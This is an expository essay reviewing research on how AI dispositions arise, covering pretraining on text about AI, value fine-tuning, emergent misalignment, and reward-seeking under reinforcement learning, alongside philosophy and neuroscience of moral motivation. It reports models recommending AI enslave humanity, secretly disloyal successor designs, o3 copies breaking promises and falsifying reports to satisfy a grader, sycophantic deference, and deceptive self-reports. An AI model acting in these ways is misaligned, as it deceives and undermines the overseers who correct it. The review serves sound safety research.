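The most direct way to test whether pretraining creates a disposition is to change the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues did this to study whether a model that takes itself to be an AI is disposed to deceive people, seek power or resist correction. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed about 9 per cent of the documents, which were either about AI or portrayed robots and other intelligent non-human characters negatively. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training data. One model's artificial documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

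The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The artificial documents covered the scenarios from the articles and podcasts but not those from the textbook, which tested whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last two columns show results for the article scenarios after identical fine-tuning, each with a different opening instruction.

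| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | Fine-tuned, told it is an AI assistant | Fine-tuned, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 9% |

The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad option about as often as a coin toss would, so it had hardly any disposition either way on these questions. Fine-tuning gave it only a weak one. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems had a strong disposition before any fine-tuning and kept most of it afterward. So a disposition that people usually associate with fine-tuning can come from pretraining text alone.

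The strangest result is in the third row, where the model that had read about bad AI systems throughout pretraining behaved better after fine-tuning than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may suppress behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it. The improvement appeared only when the documents were spread over all of pretraining. When the researchers added them in the last 1 per cent of base training, the base model chose the bad option 74 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning (with the instruction that it was an AI assistant) reduced this only to 48 per cent. Adding the good documents at the same late point reduced bad choices to 1 per cent in the base model and 14 per cent after fine-tuning.

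It is unclear how general the good disposition is. There were about 2,800 good documents for each article scenario, so the model had read a lot about very similar situations. The textbook scenarios had no such documents, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers. However, a single model wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format, with one virtuous option and one tempting one. Fiction with kind AI characters, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, reduced bad choices much less than the documents written for the scenarios. The good documents also hardly changed the models' scores on the five main personality traits, such as agreeableness.

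The disposition survived harmless further training. After another 728 million tokens of programming exercises and multiple-choice questions, the models chose the bad option about as often as before. But it did not survive when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on a narrow kind of bad advice, which was either harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. All of them began giving bad answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, and no version of the pretraining text consistently protected them.

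### A prior that gives way to evidence

Later experiments help explain why such dispositions can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had language models choose which ship to send on trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which the same ship both complied with the charter and maximised profit.

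These examples fit both motives equally well, so which motive a model learned could depend only on its priors. When following the charter later meant choosing a different ship from the most profitable one, one of the larger models followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter, and maximised profit 92 per cent of the time if it had read about profit. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which profit took priority over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time.

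Baines and colleagues regard this as a sign that the method is brittle. For a developer it is, but a good learner should do much the same, because all 8,192 examples were now consistent with maximising profit and 164 of them were inconsistent with following the charter. Reading about the charter gave the model a soft prior, which decided between the two motives only when the examples fit both. This is a problem because large fine-tuning datasets are bound to contain some examples that reward the wrong motive.

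The two versions of the charter model were also hard to tell apart in conversation. Both answered questions about the rules correctly, and both gave answers that favored following the rules over making a profit. A researcher who asked only about their values would have missed the change in their behavior.

Reading about a rule was also much less effective than training on examples of the model following it. When the fine-tuning examples showed the model following five of the charter's seven rules, it learned those five perfectly. It followed the other two, which it had only read about, 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read the charter. In a smaller model the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. This modest gain shrank considerably when the researchers used general descriptions of the two rules instead of documents that gave examples of them in use.

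### Training one value at a time

Fine-tuning on one value can also unintentionally change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects systematically, they took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. They fine-tuned copies of four base models, two OLMo and two Qwen, on one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they could do this with both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

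They then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Let *a* be the proportion of a value's scenarios in which the model sided with that value before the training, and *a′* the proportion afterwards. The effect of the training is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the proportion rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

For example, suppose a model sides with honesty in 60 per cent of cases. If training it to be kind raises this to 70 per cent, the effect on honesty is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the training closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. If the rate instead falls to 45 per cent, the effect is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25. The researchers calculated this effect for every pair of values, producing a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones for each model and training method.

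Comparing the values' descriptions, the obvious way to predict these effects before training, was almost useless. It assumes that training a model to be kind will also affect values that sound similar to kindness. The correlation between the similarity of two descriptions and the effect of training was 0.05, where 1 would mean that they ranked all the pairs in the same order.

The models' internal activity predicted the effects of training much better. The researchers found a direction in that activity for each value, much as Yu and colleagues did for care and fairness, but by comparing responses that supported the value with responses that opposed it. The similarity between two values' directions correlated at 0.45 with how training on one value affected the other. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a similarity measure gives each pair of values a single score, while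 training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness.

A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it still gives some evidence of where dispositions come from. The researchers could find the directions without training the model on any of the values. Fine-tuning determines which value is strengthened, and the model's existing associations partly determine what else changes. In a similar way, a child who associates good manners with wealth may become more snobbish when her parents praise her manners.

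These associations are similar in different models. Liu and colleagues tabulated the similarities between all 66 values for each combination of base model and training method, and the tables had an average correlation of 0.84 with each other. They see this as early evidence of a "value space" that models share, though these models too probably learned from much the same text.

### Where each disposition comes from

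The table sorts dispositions by the best available evidence. Most entries depend on a single study. "Created" means only that researchers looked for the disposition in a base model and did not find it.

| Origin | Disposition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present in base models | Rejecting deception and power-seeking when writing as an AI | Tice and colleagues found it strongly in base models that had read about well-behaved AI systems, but only faintly in one that had read ordinary text |
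| Amplified by fine-tuning | Supporting or staying neutral on public issues | Bhatia and colleagues found large early shifts towards the stances in the fine-tuning data |
| Amplified by fine-tuning | Siding with a chosen value when values conflict | Liu and colleagues could strengthen single values, with side effects that partly depended on the model's existing associations |
| Created by fine-tuning | Preferring inaction | Cheung and colleagues found it in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not the base version; the results of Itzhak and colleagues suggest that it could have been latent |
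| Created by fine-tuning | Answering "no" however the question is worded | The same comparison, with the same doubt |
| Unknown | Being more altruistic than people | Cheung and colleagues found it in fine-tuned models, but traced only the two biases to fine-tuning |
| Unknown | Claiming to do what is right even where most people would not | *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* covers only fine-tuned models |
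| Unknown | Rating moral violations differently from Americans | Kirgis tested only fine-tuned models |

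## Does knowing what people call wrong make a learner avoid it?

The ship-dispatching model that had read about the charter could still answer questions about its rules after it learned to break them for profit. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could sincerely accept a moral rule and be equally unmoved by it. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it. Externalists hold that motivation requires something besides the judgment, such as a desire to do what is right or concern for the people affected.

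Internalists can point out that motivation closely follows judgement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith describes a voter who loses an argument about which party he should support and then wants to vote for the other one. An externalist would say that the voter always wanted to do the right thing and has changed his mind about what that is. Smith objects that good people want to help their friends for the friends' sake, not merely because helping is right. Externalists point to the amoralist, who agrees that cheating is wrong but doesn't see why he should care. Many internalists allow exceptions for people who are depressed or irrational, which makes their view harder to refute.

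This dispute matters less for a learner than one might expect, because both sides can accept that someone may sort acts as other people do and still be dishonest. An externalist would say that a competent swindler judges cheating wrong but doesn't care. An internalist would say that he doesn't really judge it wrong and only knows what other people call wrong.

### Psychopaths and moral rules

People with psychopathy typically feel little guilt, fear or sympathy, so studying them is a way to test whether people can learn moral distinctions without normal emotions. Blair's 1995 study compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals, and its results suggested that psychopaths can't learn these distinctions. Their error was unexpected, since they said that even breaches of convention would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed them. Blair suspected that they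 were trying to show how much they had reformed.

The 2012 study by Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 imprisoned offenders. The researchers told them how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so condemning everything would not help. Psychopathy made no overall difference to accuracy, though IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did predict it. Maaike Cima and colleagues gave dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people, and found similar judgements in all three groups. They called their paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), but the experiment didn't measure whether they cared, and with only 14 psychopaths it could easily have missed a moderate difference in judgement. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found small differences. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas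 and at 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning.

Weak emotions therefore seem to leave the ability to sort acts mostly intact. This doesn't show that a person with no emotions could learn to sort acts, because psychopaths have some. They may also have learned the distinctions in another way, such as by listening to what other people condemn.

### Brain damage before and after learning

Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can disrupt the link between emotions and decisions. In one well-known case, surgeons removed a tumour from this region in a 35-year-old man known as EVR. His career and marriage then fell apart. But when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him for a 1991 paper, his reasoning about social and moral problems was normal or better. The philosopher Adina Roskies has argued that patients like EVR refute internalism, because they make ordinary moral judgements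 that no longer motivate them. Her critics reply that the tests concerned hypothetical people and do not show what such patients think of their own conduct when they act.

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered similar damage before they could have learned much about morality. A vehicle ran over one at 15 months, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they lied, stole and showed little guilt, and punishment had hardly any effect on them. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, discussing dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

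The contrast suggests that people need working emotional signals to acquire moral understanding but not to keep it. However, two patients are very little evidence, and they also failed to learn from losses in a gambling game, so their difficulty was not confined to morality. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2014. Patients injured during development were more willing than others to endorse harming people or breaking moral rules for their own benefit, whereas patients injured as adults rejected such acts as often as healthy people did.

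These results seem to conflict with the studies of psychopaths, but the two groups took different tests. The offenders in Aharoni's study only had to say which acts count as wrong. The patients with early damage had to give reasons or say what someone should do, and a person who knows the rules but doesn't care about them could do badly at both. The most plausible reading is that a child needs little help from emotion to learn which acts people condemn, but needs an emotional signal while she is learning if she is to treat other people's interests as reasons.

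### What a genome can specify

If such a signal exists, evolution must have found a way to attach it to the right things. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that this is difficult. A child learns concepts such as "death" or "being cheated" from experience, and which of her neurons come to represent them depends on that experience. Her genome was fixed beforehand, so it cannot contain an instruction to make those particular neurons cause distress.

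A programmer who wanted to build "cruelty is wrong" into an untrained language model would face the same difficulty, because nothing in the model yet distinguishes "cruel" from "purple". According to Turner, a genome can instead specify reactions to signals that arrive in a predictable form, such as sweetness or pain. A child who is rewarded in these simple ways comes to value the things she learns to associate with the rewards. On this view, she acquired her concern for her brother rather than having it described in her genes.

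Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, agrees that the genome can't point directly to learned concepts, but he thinks it can reach them indirectly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and earlier essays, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives. The innate part may have crude detectors for things such as faces, and the learning part trains predictors of the innate part's reactions. If a predictor has learned that a girl has a certain reaction whenever she sees her brother, it will also become active when she merely thinks about him. An innate rule such as "feel bad when the person you are thinking about is in pain" can then apply to her thoughts, although her genes don't specify where her brain stores the idea of her brother.

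Turner's account needs few innate social drives, whereas Byrnes thinks that people have several and that a learner without them would resemble a callous sociopath. The evidence from early brain damage fits either view, because the injury could have blocked either ordinary learning from reward or a specific social drive. On both views, genes could supply a signal that makes a child care about others, but not a ready-made concept of wrongness.

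### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models show more clearly that a learner can know what people call wrong and still do it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned; some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

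In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not become broadly harmful, which suggests that the effect spread because of the intention the original examples implied. If the model had not learned what insecure code and advice to enslave people have in common, there would have been little reason for training on one to lead to the other. So the model's grasp of wrongdoing probably helped its bad conduct to spread, much as the imaginary cake-hater's understanding of rewards helped it to get the worst one.

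Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied how such models describe themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored close to zero.

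| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Choice of harmful options | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Models that behaved worse generally rated themselves as worse, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. The models also changed their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care and loyalty. Answers were scored from −0.5, for full agreement with the original model's leanings, to 0.5, for the opposite. Models trained on wrong trivia moved from −0.17 to 0.09, which is closer to indifference than to a reversal. Those trained on insecure code moved the other way, to −0.29.

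Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can report on their own alignment. But a model that has learned to answer every question incorrectly might call itself harmful because "harmless" looks like the correct answer. The models trained on code, which weren't taught to answer incorrectly, rated themselves as less harmful and rarely chose harmful options. Training on correct trivia also restored the self-ratings much more than the behaviour, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the researchers scored only the worst of every ten answers for harmfulness. Vaugrante and colleagues also warn that a deceptive model could misreport its state. Still, at least some of these models could apply the word "harmful" to their own conduct without becoming any less harmful, as an externalist would expect. An internalist could reply that such a model is only repeating what people would call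 it.

### Two rules that fit the same rewards

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, a grader gives the rewards. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. If it always rewards the right act, a model that has learned "do what is right" will behave the same throughout training as one that has learned "do what the grader rewards". Researchers call the second kind of model a reward-seeker. Similarly, a child could understand that secret theft is wrong but learn only to avoid rebukes.

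Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Let *s* measure how much of the trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. If *T* is the trait's average level, its change is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to show the trait. This covariance is a term in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step makes these answers 10 per cent more likely and the others 10 per cent less likely. Agreement then rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and the covariance is 0.05.

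To test this, Soubki and colleagues gave a small Qwen model multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Rewarding accuracy had taught the model to defer because deferring was often an easy way to be accurate.

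If doing right and seeking reward always earned the same scores, the covariance between motive and reward would be zero, and this kind of selection would favour neither. But real graders make mistakes, and those mistakes all favour seeking reward. When a grader rewards a wrong act, the example is evidence against "do what is right" but fits "do what the grader rewards". A reward can be evidence against the second motive only if the model has misjudged what the grader wants.

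A few grading mistakes can outweigh a strong prior. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "do what is right" over "do what the grader rewards", and each rule gives a 95 per cent probability to the act it recommends and 5 per cent to the alternative. Examples on which the rules agree leave the odds unchanged. Each example in which the grader rewards the wrong act divides the odds by 19, so after three of them the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of "do what the grader rewards". Reinforcement learning does not calculate odds in this way, but the charter model behaved rather like this learner when it stopped following its rules after 2 per cent of its examples contradicted them.

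### Does reinforcement learning favour the grader?

Variety in training might also favour reward-seeking. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that each work on only one kind of task. If a learner gets 1,000 rounds of practice split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit gets 100 rounds, and with 100 kinds, each gets ten. Reasoning about reward works on every task, so it gets all 1,000 rounds in both cases, provided that practice on one task helps with the others. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can therefore win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

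The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a model do it by thinking about reward. Its main simulations also assume that reward-seeking earns more on average from the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

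Even if the essay is correct about variety, "do what is right" also applies in every environment. Variety favors general motives over narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself determine which general motive will win. Reward-seeking has the further advantage that it never loses reward when the grader makes a mistake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a family of motives that score as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

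The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that contained no safety training. A model trying to satisfy the grader behaves like one trying to satisfy its developers when both want the same thing, so they changed what the models believed each wanted. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. They trained another version on documents that reversed the two preferences.

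Each model had promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool. It then faced a programming task that it could finish only with that tool. The upper rows of the table show the behavior expected from different motives, and the lower rows show how often the models broke their promise.

| Motive or model | Grader wants the task finished, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task finished |
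|---|---|---|
| Values honesty itself | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Follows the leaders | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Follows the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| o3, early in training | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| o3, late in training | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The late model followed the grader closely, and a second test on falsifying reports gave a similar result. This model had broken the promise at nearly the same rate before it read the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite.

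The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also covers choices with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between users, leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

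The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can make a model favour the grader over what people intended, but not that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had less of this training, or a different kind.

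### What could break the tie

A stronger prior would help. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI systems can make a model lean towards good conduct before reinforcement learning begins, and that leaning may grow during reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways a model's starting point can affect what reinforcement learning amplifies. But a prior decides between two rules only while the data fit both, so developers would also have to keep the grader's mistakes rare or make them harmless. One method is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit a flawed test, so that exploiting it no longer conflicts with what they want. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy.

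Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare under pressure, and found evidence that the benefits could extend beyond the training. This makes good conduct more common, but a model that seeks reward would also aim for a high score on an honesty test. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may only teach such a model more about what its grader rewards.

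A signal that doesn't depend on a judge would separate the two rules more reliably. A girl who hits her brother while nobody is watching isn't scolded, but she still sees him cry. If his distress upsets her, hitting him feels bad even in secret, which the rule "avoid what adults punish" doesn't predict. This signal requires only a reaction to another person's suffering, not a concept of wrongness, and Byrnes thinks the innate part of the brain provides roughly that reaction.

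It is hard to give a language model an equivalent of the girl's distress. Her distress depends on her own understanding that her brother is hurt, so she can't remove it by deceiving her parents. If developers trained a model on a score based on what happens to people, it could learn to raise the score without helping those people. To copy the girl's distress, developers would have to base the training signal on the model's internal representation of harm. But the directions for care that Yu and colleagues found partly track topics such as babies and health, so a model could satisfy a signal based on them by changing the subject.
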